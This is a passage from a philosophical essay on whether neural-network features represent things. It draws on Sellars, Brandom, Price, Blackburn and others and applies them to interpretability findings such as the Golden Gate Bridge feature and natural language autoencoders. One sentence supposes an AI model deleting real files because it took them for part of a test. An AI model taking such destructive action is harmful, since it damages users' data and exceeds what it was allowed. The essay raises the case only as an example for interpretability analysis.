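It is less certain whether the feature itself is a ·Golden Gate Bridge·. Its entries match fairly well, because it fires on pictures of the bridge and on its names. But it also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and an English speaker who called Alcatraz the Golden Gate Bridge would be making a mistake.

The evidence about inference is weaker. Amplifying the feature led the model to write about tolls and fog, but this may be mere association. A name supports more specific inferences. Someone who accepts "the Golden Gate Bridge is orange" and "the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" should also accept that something orange opened in 1937. Researchers could test whether the feature plays a part in such reasoning by changing it in one of the premises and seeing whether the model stops drawing the conclusion. The match is worst for exits from language into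 action, since a model that only writes text cannot drive to the bridge. A model that can book a tour of the bridge through other software comes closer.

According to Sellars, how much of the role has to match depends on the purpose of the classification. Suppose that Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both", while we used "or" only for "one or the other but not both". We would still count "oder"s as ·or·s for some purposes, because of what the two words have in common, but not for others, such as translating a contract. Similarly, a company that wants to keep its chatbot off the subject of the bridge may accept the label because of the feature's typical causes and effects, but a researcher who wants to explain how the model worked out a route across the bay needs the inferences to match too.

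So the person who classifies the feature decides which parts of its role count, but not whether the feature has them. For example, "references to coffee" is the wrong label for the feature that also fires on "coffin" if we want to predict what the model will write about funerals. On this view, there is no single fact about what a feature represents. A feature may be a ·Golden Gate Bridge· by one standard and not by another, and no further fact makes either standard correct. Most researchers could probably accept this, but it is less welcome to someone who is investigating a model's misconduct and wants to know what the model was really thinking about.

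### "Of" and "about"

Sellars explained "means" and "stands for", but people also say what somebody is talking *about*. Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, has the most detailed pragmatist account of this. It starts from a practice he calls scorekeeping. When someone asserts something, others treat them as committed to it and to what follows from it, and as entitled to it or not, depending on the reasons. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, explains that for Brandom, a complete list of the commitments and entitlements that go with a sentence would capture what it means. To understand a language is to be able to keep track of them.

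Everybody has to keep at least two sets of accounts, because other people's commitments differ from one's own. Suppose a villager tells a visitor that the old mill road floods in winter. The visitor believes that this is the road marked on the map as the B312, a number the villager has never heard. The visitor can report the remark in two ways:

- The villager says that the old mill road floods in winter.
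- The villager says of the B312 that it floods in winter.

The report with "of" combines the two sets of accounts. The words after "that" give a commitment the visitor attributes to the villager, while the words after "of" express the visitor's own commitment, which depends on the belief that the old mill road is the B312. The villager might not recognise the remark in this form, but it is more useful to anyone planning a route by the map. It also identifies the road one would have to inspect to find out whether the villager is right.

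In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argued that this is the basic job of "of" and "about" when we talk about what people say and think. People with different beliefs need to use one another's claims as premises, and these words let them restate somebody else's claim in their own terms. If everyone had the same beliefs, we would have little use for them. Nobody chooses the words after "of" from a neutral position. If the visitor has misread the map and the mill road is really the B314, a third person will say that the villager was talking about the B314, but this relies on the third person's own beliefs about roads, which a fourth might dispute.

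We can likewise say that the image classifier that fires on a fox takes the fox to be a dog. "Fox" is our word for what was in front of the camera, and "dog" is what we attribute to the classifier, so the mistake is a difference between our commitments and the classifier's. This would solve the puzzle about misrepresentation elegantly, but only if the classifier has commitments. If we attribute "dog or fox at dusk" to it instead, there is no mistake, so we need grounds for choosing between the two attributions. A person who calls a fox a dog has to take it back when someone points out the tail, but it is hard to say what would count as taking it back for an activation.

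### Explaining a word without translating it

Brandom explains "of" and "about" by describing what people must do to use them, rather than by translating them into other words. He calls a vocabulary suitable for such a description a pragmatic metavocabulary.

His discussion of "here" and "now" shows how this differs from giving a definition. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but stays in the office until realising that it is starting *now*. No sentence with a clock time in place of "now" would express what the professor has just realised. Yet we can give the rule for "now" without relying on the word: at a time *t*, a speaker may say "the meeting is starting now" if the meeting starts at *t*. Anyone who can follow this rule can use the word, although the rule doesn't translate it.

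A theory of functional role might succeed in the same way. It could fail to define "represents" and still describe everything people have to do to use the word. According to Brandom, to use "of" and "about" people have to undertake commitments, attribute commitments to others, and restate those commitments using their own beliefs. This description contains no representational vocabulary, but it does contain "commitment" and "entitlement", which concern what people ought to do and may do. Brandom does not think that facts about behaviour alone can replace these words, so he offers less than a reductionist wants.

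He doesn't think that every theory of representation is acceptable, either. His writings as a whole put three conditions on one:

- It can't take representation as an unexplained starting point, and has to describe what people do that makes representational talk appropriate.
- It can't assign contents one at a time, because a claim has content only through its connections with other claims.
- It has to explain how the thing represented sets a standard for whatever represents it, so that a claim about the B312 is right or wrong depending on the B312.

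Labelling features one by one, by the passages that activate them most, fits poorly with the condition about connections. Research on circuits fits better because it traces how features affect one another. The condition about standards is the hardest for a network to meet, as the fox example showed.

### Where Brandom and Price disagree

Brandom and Price agree more than Price's global expressivism might suggest. Brandom (2018) holds that people who make semantic, normative, logical or probabilistic claims are doing something quite different from describing how the world is, and Price would largely agree. Both explain the use of representational words without taking representation for granted, and both would let people keep saying that a chart represents a coast.

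Price and Brandom disagree about what this kind of explanation entitles us to. Price thinks that once we know why people say "true" and "refers", a theory of language has no further need for truth and reference. Brandom thinks that if we can say what people do with "about", and what they couldn't do without it, we understand the word well enough to use it in a theory of meaning. In *Intentionality as a Pragmatically Mediated Semantic Relation*, Brandom (2006) describes the difference in temperament. He wants to make pragmatism a tool for everyday constructive work, rather than for occasional attacks on conceptual confusion such as Rorty's attack on Descartes.

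In general, we can still use a notion in explanations after we have explained it by something else. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of molecules, and plumbers still explain a burst pipe by last night's temperature. But this comparison supports Brandom only if representation explains things the way temperature does. He has shown that "of" and "about" help people report and use one another's claims. That leaves open whether a claim's being about the B312 causes anything, and Price could accept the whole story about the villager while denying that it does.

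### Must activations answer for anything?

Sellars and Brandom both explain meaning by rules that speakers hold each other to. This explanation doesn't seem to fit activations, since speakers don't hold a direction in the residual stream to rules or expect it to give reasons. Brandom (2026), in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, distinguishes understanding from the "mere reliable differential responsiveness" of thermostats and land mines. Much of the evidence for the bridge feature shows this kind of responsiveness, in that the feature fires on some inputs and not on others.

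The same is true of neurons, though, and people can still give reasons. Sellars thought that we understand inner thoughts by analogy with speech, as states whose roles resemble those of utterances. An activation might similarly get its content from what it contributes to a model's outputs, if the outputs are moves in a practice of giving reasons. Philosophers who apply Brandom to language models disagree about whether the outputs are such moves.

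Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models don't make real assertions. The argument relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. Brandom calls the view that there is no such difference "regularism". It runs into the disjunction problem, because "fire on dogs, and on foxes at dusk" is a regularity too, so regularism can't count firing on a fox at dusk as a mistake. Sambrotta points out that adults who teach a child to speak reinforce some noises, but they also treat the child as having made a commitment and as answerable for it. Training gives a language model only the statistics of which words follow which, so when the model offers reasons or retracts a statement, Sambrotta counts this as simulating assertion.

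Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits language models well, partly because it doesn't start from speakers' intentions. In their view, norms enter the model through human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). This training minimises

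$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y*_w is the answer that people preferred, *y*_l is the one they liked less, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two answers have the same score, the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

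People's standards affect the outcome, but the formula includes only which answer won. One person may reject an answer because it contradicts itself and another because it sounds rude, but both rejections contribute to the loss in the same way, and the model isn't given the reasons. This partly supports Sambrotta. With enough verdicts, though, a model may still learn to avoid contradictions, and Sellars considered this kind of avoidance the most important part of a word's function. Arai and Tsugawa themselves see a tension between Brandom's theory, which is about sentences and reasons, and a network that computes with numbers below the level of words.

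Sambrotta's remark about statistics is weaker than it looks, because it describes what the training rewards and not what the network does as a result. Othello-GPT's training rewarded only the prediction of the next move, but the network learned to keep track of the board. Sellars also required less of new speakers than Sambrotta does. He says that the functioning that gives words their meaning can exist in a new speaker as mere regularity, while the parents know the rules and try to keep the child's speech in line with them. The people who rank a chatbot's answers have a job similar to the parents'. The main difference is that the child will later criticise other people's speech, and eventually its own. Some chatbots can criticise a draft too, but Sambrotta would call this more simulation.

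Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes being responsive to norms from owning them. Being responsive means following and adjusting to norms in ways that keep a conversation working, while owning them means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one to account. If a model says that the capital of France is Paris, a user can conclude that Paris is in France and that Lyon isn't the capital, and the model will adjust its answers when the user corrects it. Leighton concludes that language models take part in linguistic practice because they are responsive to its norms, although they are not answerable to them as responsible agents are. People also correct maps and diagrams and rely on their content, even though maps and diagrams have no minds.

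Fenoglio (2026) concedes less in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that in a conversation with a language model, only people judge whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it has whatever standing people give it. Fenoglio regards standing as a position rather than an ability. To make a commitment, one has to be open to challenge and sanction by others and bear the consequences. On this view, no evidence about a model's behaviour or activations could show that it makes commitments. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which Lindsey injected concepts into a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes, though very unreliably, report them. For Fenoglio, such results concern causes and have no bearing on standing. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems the required position.

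If standing depends on position, it can differ between two copies of the same model. One company might run its copy within an institution that could challenge and sanction it in the right way, while another ran its copy as an ordinary product. The activations and every prediction researchers made from them would be the same, but only one copy would be making assertions. Fenoglio's standard therefore counts against the claim that the network is responsible for its own mistakes, but it can't count against any claim about what a feature does inside the network.

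The rules might also come from outside the model. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words may refer because the model has a place in the linguistic community whose texts trained it. Most people who say "uranium" couldn't identify a lump of it and rely on others who can. If a model's words borrow their reference in this way, the community's rules determine whether its sentences are correct, even if the model isn't answerable for them. This would settle very little about the model's reliability. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, observes that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements, and uses Brandom's ideas to turn attention to commitment and accountability. One can also apply these ideas to the text alone. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes a score for how far the confidence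 of a model's prose exceeds the support it gives, since readers may use an overconfident claim as a premise.

Researchers can also judge an activation by the rules that people apply to the sentence it helps produce. If the bridge feature fires on the passage about Lisbon and the model then writes that the bridge there is in California, the sentence is false by the ordinary rules of English. If researchers suppress the feature, rerun the passage and find that the model now writes "Portugal", they have a good reason to call the firing a mistake, because it led to a sentence that readers would correct.

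## The no-exit problem: explaining representation from inside a language

Sellars, Brandom and Price all explain words like "means" and "about" by describing what people do with them. But such a description uses words that it doesn't explain, and explaining those would require others. Every explanation of a way of talking therefore has to take some way of talking for granted. The philosopher Robert Kraut, who published *Varieties of Pragmatism* in 1990, called this the no-exit problem.

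If the problem is serious, it threatens functional accounts of activations before anyone looks at a network. Whether it is serious depends on what the objector means, because it is easy to run three arguments together:

- A theory of representation is itself a representation, so it presupposes what it is meant to explain.
- An explanation of what a state represents needs words for the things represented, such as "bridge".
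- We can identify an activation's role only by using concepts we already have.

### Blackburn on tables and chairs

Kraut's problem is now best known from Blackburn (2013), in *Pragmatism*. Blackburn is used to attacks from philosophers who think his expressivism offers only a sham version of moral facts, but here he defends himself against more radical pragmatists, who think he keeps too much of the old talk of reference and truth. He writes that Price sees him as a sad Moses who helped show others the way to the Promised Land but never managed to enter it.

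Talk about ordinary objects keeps him out. In his view, somebody is a pragmatist about an area of talk if they explain how people come to talk that way and their explanation meets two conditions. The first, which Thomasson quotes in *What Can Global Pragmatists Say About Ordinary Objects?*, is that the explanation "eschews any use of the referring expressions of the discourse". The second is that it does not look for referents for the terms, or for facts that make the sentences true.

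Moral talk passes the test, because a pragmatist can explain it without claiming that anything is right or wrong. Following David Hume, the pragmatist can begin with creatures who feel pain and pleasure, love and hate, and who can take up a point of view they share with others, and then explain why they would start to call things right and wrong. Talk of numbers passes too. An explanation in the spirit of Gottlob Frege begins with tigers, eggs and warriors, adds an ability to tally them, and ends with people who find number words useful.

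Both stories take people, tigers and eggs for granted. If we ask why people talk about medium-sized objects at all, Blackburn thinks we can only give a "flat-footed stutter" and say that they do it because such objects surround them. This answer uses the terms it was supposed to explain, so by his definition nobody can be a pragmatist about tables and chairs.

The difference suggests a test, the Eleatic criterion. It is named after the visitor from Elea in Plato's *Sophist*, who proposes that a thing is real if it has the power to affect other things or be affected by them. Applied to language, the test is whether we have to mention the things people talk about, as causes, to explain why people talk about them. We have to mention tables to explain talk of tables, which is a reason to say that such talk represents tables. Talk of duties can be explained without citing duties as causes, so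 an expressivist is free to explain it without saying that it represents duties.

Blackburn also leaves room for a "rolling" pragmatism, in which we explain each area of talk from another. We rely on talk about feelings to explain moral talk, and on something else to explain talk about feelings. A dictionary explains all its words this way. A reader who knows no English can't get started with it, but that doesn't make any of its definitions wrong. Researchers could likewise explain the bridge feature by how people use the bridge's name, and then explain that use by what people see and where they drive. The last step is a problem because they would be explaining why people say "bridge" partly by the fact that there is a bridge.

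### Explaining digestion while digesting

The broadest of the three arguments concerns theories of representation in general, not bridges in particular. Any such theory is about something, such as neurons, speakers or activations. Whoever states it is already representing these things, and so seems to be reasoning in a circle.

But a biologist can explain digestion while digesting lunch. The explanation is about enzymes, acid and the lining of the intestine. It would be circular if one of its premises were that food gets digested, but the biologist's own digestion isn't a premise, just one of the processes that keep the biologist alive to give the explanation. Exercising a capacity is different from using the concept of it. Children digest food for years before they learn that they do, and they talk about dogs well before they can say that a word refers to something.

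Researchers who write that the bridge feature's value is max(0, **w** · **x** + *c*) are using "**w**" to represent a particular list of weights, but their claim is about multiplication and addition. We can follow the calculation from the input tokens to the feature's value without any premise about what anything stands for. The description "the feature fires on text that mentions the bridge" does rely on such a premise, because "mentions" already involves the concept of representation that the description is supposed to help explain. This makes that particular description circular, and researchers can look for a better one.

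Someone might object that the comparison is unfair, because people offer a theory of representation as a correct representation of something, whereas nobody offers a theory of digestion as a piece of digestion. People who offer a theory of representation are then committed to calling it true, and truth is one of the notions they hoped to explain. People who assert a theory should be willing to call it true, but that willingness comes with the assertion, and the explanation doesn't depend on it. A researcher who reports that a feature fires on the token "coff" doesn't infer this from the premise that the report is true. A minimalist would add that calling the report true is hardly more than making it again.

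The argument looks stronger against people who deny that anything represents. If no sentence is about anything, neither is their denial, and it is unclear what they are telling us. Paul Churchland, who thought that science might show that there are no beliefs, answered a similar charge in 1981 with a parody about vital spirit, the substance once supposed to make bodies alive. In the parody, a believer in vital spirit tells a doubter that, if the doubter is right, the doubter has no vital spirit, and so is dead and can't be asserting anything. The believer has assumed that living things need vital spirit, which is what the doubter disputes. Similarly, accusing people who deny representation of saying nothing depends on assuming that saying something requires the kind of representation they deny. Functional accounts don't need this defence, since they are attempts to explain what representation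 is. Price doesn't need it either, because he has no objection to people saying that sentences represent things.

The argument that a theory of representation presupposes representation fails. Nobody can prove without using representations that our representations are reliable, or prove without reasoning that reasoning works. These are hard problems about knowledge, but they also arise for a theory of volcanoes, and geologists can still explain volcanoes.

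### What follows from needing the word "bridge"

The argument about ordinary objects is harder to dismiss. To explain why one feature fires on sentences in Chinese, Greek and Russian that share no string, researchers eventually have to say that there is a bridge, that people cross it and look at it, and that some of them write about it afterwards. An object description of the feature therefore needs the word "bridge" or some substitute, so it doesn't meet Blackburn's definition of a pragmatist explanation. It even seems to support representationalism by the Eleatic criterion, because the bridge is one of the causes of the talk.

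However, the definition combines two prohibitions, and the object description breaks only one. Take the statement "Light from the bridge reaches people's eyes, and they say 'bridge'." The word is used once for a steel structure and once, in quotation marks, for a noise. Someone can make this statement without claiming that the noise refers to the structure or looking for a referent. A functional account of representation has to avoid "refers" and "represents", but it may mention bridges. A long-armed role has to include them, because the "bridge" unit and the "illness" unit differed only in what lay outside their networks.

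The Eleatic criterion leads to representationalism only with a further principle, perhaps that words represent whatever we must mention to explain their use. That principle is false, because we can't explain why people say "ouch" without mentioning injuries, yet "ouch" doesn't refer to injuries or describe them. Defenders of the criterion can reply that they apply it only to referring expressions, and that "ouch" isn't one. But then they have to know which expressions refer before they can use the criterion, so they can't use it to explain what reference is.

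Dragons are a problem for the criterion too. A model that has read a lot of fantasy presumably has a feature that fires on passages about dragons in several languages and makes words like "hoard" more likely. To explain this feature, we would mention storytellers and illustrators, but never a dragon, because there aren't any. If we used the Eleatic criterion to determine what features represent, the bridge feature would represent a bridge, but the dragon feature would not represent dragons. Yet the two features could play similar roles in the network, and the label "dragon" could be just as good for predicting what the model writes. So a thing doesn't have to be among a feature's causes for its name to be a useful label. Dragons also count against the simplest informational theories, since no state carries information about whether a dragon is present when the answer never varies.

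The criterion does draw attention to a real difference between features. Suppose one feature fires on passages about bridges and another on passages about wrongdoing. To explain where the passages about bridges came from, we would have to say that there are bridges. For the passages about wrongdoing, we would mention people who disapproved of things, and we could leave open whether any of those things were wrong. But this is a difference in the features' causes, and an object description can state it without representational vocabulary.

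Thomasson lists further reasons Blackburn gives for treating tables differently from duties. People are sensitive to what tables do and can't help noticing it. Blackburn would notice, for example, if his chair collapsed. And the point of believing in tables is that they explain what people experience. These are good reasons to say that people track tables, but they don't carry over well to a language model. The bridge feature's response is automatic, since a fixed formula determines it, but the feature responds to text or images rather than to the bridge.

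### Thomasson's three questions

Thomasson accepts these differences but thinks that Blackburn's stutter comes from an unclear question. If someone asks why Judy bought the car, the right answer depends on the contrast they have in mind. They may want to know why she bought the car and not the truck, or why she bought it when she could have leased it. Thomasson finds three such contrasts in the question of why people talk about ordinary objects:

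1. Why do people describe tables and trees, when they might not have described anything?
2. Why do they describe tables and trees, and not dragons and phlogiston?
3. Why do they describe tables and trees, and not particles arranged tablewise and treewise?

Thomasson follows Price in using Brandom's account of the purpose of assertions to explain why people describe anything at all. One can explain why it is useful for people to make claims and hold each other to them without saying what the claims are about.

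The contrast with dragons, in particular, makes people want to answer that trees exist and dragons don't. Thomasson answers that the concept of a tree helps us to predict, explain and find our way around, and that it doesn't depend on illusions or other mistakes. She accepts that the world helps to determine which concepts succeed, but she denies that only one vocabulary is right for describing how it does so. We can say that a farm has turkeys on it or that it has particles arranged turkeywise. Either way, conditions there are right for using the word "turkey", and they wouldn't be on a farm with nothing but dirt.

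Some philosophers have seriously developed the idea of particles arranged turkeywise. Peter van Inwagen denies that there are chairs, but he doesn't want to be mistaken for a madman who thinks that there is nothing where the chair seems to be. So he says that there are particles there, arranged chairwise. Looking harder can't settle whether he is right, because everything would look the same either way.

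Thomasson thinks that people use the language of tables and trees because it suits creatures like us. She draws on the psychologist Susan Carey, who argues that natural selection gave us some basic concepts, including that of a medium-sized object. Even young infants track objects by whether they move along continuous paths and hold together, and Carey finds similar abilities in rhesus macaques and cotton-top tamarins. It matters to an animal's survival whether the thing on the ground is a snake or a branch, but not whether there is really a snake or only particles arranged snakewise, since the bite would be the same. So evolution can't have favoured the concept of an object for matching the ultimate contents of the world.

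This is a convincing answer to the question about particles. It also explains the stutter, because nobody can define their most basic concepts in terms of simpler ones. It is less convincing as an answer to Blackburn. Thomasson sets aside the contrast with dragons, arguing that dragons would be medium-sized objects too and so can't be what Blackburn had in mind. But Blackburn cares about why charts help sailors, and if we ask why the concept of a rock is useful to a captain, the obvious answer is that there are rocks. Thomasson accepts this answer once we have the concept, as long as we don't take it to show that an inventory of the world that includes rocks is the only true one. So both would explain talk about rocks partly by rocks, but they disagree about whether that makes the explanation representationalist.

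Thomasson's contrasts also help with features. A researcher who asks why a model has a bridge feature may want to know why it doesn't have a separate response for each string. The answer may be that many passages about the bridge continue in similar ways, so a shared response helps the model predict them. Or the researcher may want to know why the model has a feature for this bridge and none for some village footbridge. That depends on what people wrote, and therefore on the bridges they had seen and heard about. Finally, someone might ask why the label is "bridge" rather than "particles arranged bridgewise". We use "bridge" because it is the word we have. The feature's causes and effects can't settle the choice, because whenever the bridge led someone to write a passage, so did the particles.

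We need to mention the bridge itself only when we explain why the model has a feature for this bridge and not another, and there it is one cause among others, like flour in an explanation of a loaf. An object description does need a word for the bridge, but that doesn't undermine the functional account.

### Confined to a language

In a 1999 lecture that he published in 2026, Price begins with the platitude that nobody can describe the world from outside language. We have to use the concepts we happen to have. He calls this "linguistic imprisonment", though he acknowledges that the phrase is ironic. Price thinks the platitude can matter, because our concepts may depend on accidental facts about what we are like. Some philosophers find it harmless, since it doesn't seem to stop us from saying anything.

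Price separates two ways this could happen. Some concepts may depend on a creature's "hardware", so that nobody with a different body or brain could use them. And different groups of concepts may do different jobs, as expressivists believe "good" and "red" do. If both are true, Price thinks, we are especially trapped, because we can't switch to the concepts of a differently built creature, and we can't assume its concepts do the same jobs as ours. He considers it an empirical question whether this is our situation, and thinks it very likely is.

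One possible way out is to state the dependence openly. If our use of "red" depends on our eyes, perhaps "that's red" means that it produces a certain state in eyes like ours, which even a creature with no eyes could say. Price argues that this can't work for every word, because people can't learn every word from a definition. They must learn some by acquiring the right habits, and they can do this without having any concept of those habits. He also thinks it would be wasteful to mention what everyone has in common. If we all had rose-tinted corneas, there would be no point in mentioning them in every remark about colour.

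Causation may not offer another way out, even though causes connect our words to things whatever concepts we have. In Davidson's account, two people come to think about the same thing when the causes of their responses trace back to the same object. Price points out that this works only if the two already respond in similar ways, and he quotes Davidson's remark that we "could not learn from creatures very unlike ourselves".

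Davidson was writing about people, but we can try his idea on a researcher and a language model that read the same sentence about the bridge. Their causal lines first meet at the sentence, and further back they also meet at its writer, the bridge, and the engineers who designed the bridge. The causes alone give us no reason to stop at the bridge. We stop there because the sentence is about the bridge, and "about" is one of the words we were trying to explain. A theory of use or history may give us another reason, but we need some such theory in addition to the causes.

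Price objects that people who identify reference with some pattern of causes argue in a circle when they choose the pattern, and again when they propose an answer. Suppose one philosopher identifies reference with pattern P and another with pattern Q. To find out who is right, we would have to know which pattern the word "reference" is connected to. But it may be connected to P in the way that P requires and to Q in the way that Q requires, so each theory can be correct by its own standard. Price calls this an equation with too many variables, and thinks the argument is essentially Putnam's. Researchers who stipulate what they mean by "represents" avoid the circle, but they can't claim to have discovered what people already meant by the word.

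### Starting from causes

Functional accounts also rely on the word "cause", and Price raises the possibility that we have the concept of causation only because we are agents who deliberate and act. If so, we would explain talk about causes by deliberation. But deliberation seems to involve representing one's options, and a functional account explains representation by causes, so the explanation would be circular.

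Price's distinction between what our use of a word depends on and what we say with it provides an answer. People's use of "red" depends on their eyes, but they aren't talking about their eyes when they call a tomato red. Similarly, a researcher who reports that amplifying a feature caused the model to write about tolls isn't talking about anyone's deliberation, even if only an agent could have had the concept of a cause. Our explanations of why people have these words may be circular, as a rolling pragmatist would expect, but it doesn't follow that a definition of representation in causal terms is circular.

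The philosopher Brandon Beasley objects that Price's subject naturalism gives scientific language a special position by explaining people's talk in scientific terms. He argues that a global expressivist can't defend that position by saying that science represents the world as it really is. Price does seem to lack this defence, but he can say that he starts from science because it is good at explaining what animals do, including those that talk. He also doesn't treat science as a view from nowhere, since he suggests that it may be possible only for agents. The objection means that he can't reject Brandom's "commitment" and "entitlement" just because no science uses them. It has little effect on interpretability researchers, who can test causal claims about activations by intervening, whatever the right philosophy of science is.

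### What confinement means for features

Of the three arguments, only the one about concepts we already have survives. It limits what researchers can find, but it doesn't make their explanations circular. Unlike a network, researchers have bodies, see colours and act. When they collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what these have in common, they will notice similarities that matter to creatures like themselves. This worked well for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But a feature that grouped passages in a way that matters to nobody might look like noise, or be given the nearest human label. Using a language model to write the labels doesn't remove the problem, because the model learned its vocabulary from people. Even a model trained to describe its own activations does so in a human language.

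This limit doesn't support representationalism. Someone needs the concept of a bridge to label the feature, whether they claim that it *represents* the bridge or only that bridges are among its distant causes. The limit affects numerical descriptions least, because anyone who can multiply and add can follow them, but a reader can't learn from them which of the countless patterns in the numbers are worth naming.

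Researchers also aren't limited to existing words. English has no word for what activates the supposed coffee feature in Llama 3.1, but Ronge and colleagues could still describe it by combining two familiar ideas, tokens and the letters c-o-f-f.

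## What interpretability research would lose without the word "represents"

The sentence "This feature fires on the letters c-o-f-f" contains no representational word. If researchers could report all their findings this way, they might not need the word "represents". Several philosophers of science ask what purpose the word serves for scientists, whether or not it names a relation.

### Content as a gloss

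Frances Egan, in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), thinks that the word "represents" helps scientists but isn't part of their theories. Mace and Roskies explain her reasoning in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. A computational theory of the brain picks out certain physical states as vehicles and maps them to mathematical objects, so that we can say which function the brain computes. Egan is a realist about the vehicles and the computation. Scientists then add an "intentional gloss", saying that a vehicle represents a face or a place. The gloss shows which everyday ability the mathematics explains, and it singles out the links in a long causal chain that matter to the scientist. It can also serve as a placeholder for a discovery not yet made. But in Egan's view the gloss describes no real relation, so the theory "incurs no explanatory debt" and philosophers don't have to explain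 what such a relation would be.

For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the theory would consist of the direction **d**, the formula for the feature's value, and its effects on later layers. The description of the feature as being about the bridge would belong to the gloss. If Egan is right, the reductive theories of content answer a question that doesn't arise in interpretability research.

Mace and Roskies object that neuroscientists can't find the vehicles without the gloss. Experimenters look for a signal that correlates with something they already have in mind, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally say that the signal represents it. As they refine the idea, they may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a neuron's spikes rather than their rate, or a population of cells rather than a single cell. If what counts as a vehicle depends partly on content, it is odd to be a realist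 about vehicles and leave content out of the theory. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might use only causal language, but they think a philosophy of neuroscience should also cover the work that leads to that theory.

Egan's case is stronger for neural networks than for brains, because researchers can read every activation and a sparse autoencoder finds its directions before anyone labels them. But a probe for refusal needs examples already sorted into refusals and answers.

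Rosa Cao, another pragmatist, builds this dependence into her account. A state is a candidate representation relative to a probe, meaning any method that lets researchers pick out the state and find it again. Researchers must also be able to change the state and get effects that fit the role they have given it, which excludes arbitrary groupings of activations that happen to correlate with something. Careful interpretability researchers already work roughly this way, but they need some idea of what a representation of refusal should do before they can check whether a state does it.

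### Borrowing a model from the world

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks we can understand explanations that use "represents" by looking at what the word enables scientists to do, without saying what a representation is. Similarly, an ecologist can explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees, even though biologists tend to agree that no single thing makes something a fish or a tree.

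According to Richmond, the word "represents" lets researchers use a structure outside a system as a model of what happens inside it. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, contains a pin in a slot. Researchers who take this part to represent an irregularity in the moon's motion can use that motion to model how the part moves. Similarly, researchers who say that Othello-GPT represents the board can use the rules of Othello to predict which activations will change after a move.

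On this account, mistakes are departures from the model. For example, people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet, which doesn't fit a model in which the brain sorts things into faces and non-faces. Scientists can call this a misrepresentation and set it aside, much as mineralogists set aside imperfect crystals. If such errors reveal how the system works, scientists can study them instead.

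This would deal with the fox at dusk without any theory of function. Firing on the fox is a mistake if researchers do best by modelling the classifier as a dog detector. Richmond points out that the choice of model isn't arbitrary, because a good model also has to fit the rest of what the system does. Still, the choice depends partly on what researchers want to explain. That is awkward for someone investigating whether an AI model deleted real files because it took them for part of a test. Two investigators with different interests shouldn't both be right if they give opposite answers.

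Richmond also warns against turning the account into a definition. If a system represented whatever models it well, your hippocampus would represent other people's hippocampi, because their brains are excellent models of yours.

Researchers who leave the word undefined can conclude too much from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* accepts the loose engineering use but objects to the inference behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its proponents had found that larger models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and they suggested that the models are converging on a representation of one underlying reality. But measuring agreement can't establish what any state represents. Gröger and colleagues later showed that chance correlations also increase as models grow, and much of the agreement disappeared when they corrected for this. The narrower claim that the models'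 activations agree would have needed less correction.

### Knowledge that no feature stands for

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that neural networks probably don't have a separate feature for every piece of knowledge. If they did, a catalogue of features with their causes and effects might completely replace talk of representation. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A cell in a spreadsheet represents a figure explicitly, but a system can represent something tacitly just by being disposed to behave in the right way. A chess player can move knights correctly without consulting an inner statement of the rule. Some rules must be applied without such a lookup, because if applying a rule always meant looking up another inner item, the lookups would never end.

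Suppose that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses one chess move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave it better results on average. The choice in some sense reflects knowledge that the move is better, but the reasons may be encoded only in the search as a whole. Someone could check every feature and find nothing that stands for those reasons. This matters for safety because some researchers hoped to show that a model is harmless by listing all its features and checking each one.

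Other states may have a clear role but no counterpart in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network could do something similar. The passages that most activate the counter might look like noise, because its role concerns the network's own steps. Smith concludes, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that seemed to carry a noun's number (singular or plural) in one circuit, although the passages that activated them most suggested something more specific.

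A functional account can handle the counter, because anyone who knows the counter's role knows all there is to know about it. AlphaZero's knowledge is harder to explain this way. "It knows that this move is better" helps us predict what the program will do, but there is no single vehicle whose role we could describe instead, so we would have to describe the behaviour of the whole program. In 2025, Smith co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which DeepMind's team reported that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

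### Explanations that have to rebuild the activations

Natural language autoencoders make a good test case, because their output is full of representational claims but their training objective contains none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the activations **h** of a target model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, at one layer. A second network, the verbalizer, receives **h** at a point where it would normally receive the numbers for a word, and writes a few short paragraphs. A third network, the reconstructor, sees only this text and has to produce the activations again. Training minimises

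$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where *z* is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Researchers compare the error with what they would get by always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder has an error of 0.15, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variance. The ones for Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

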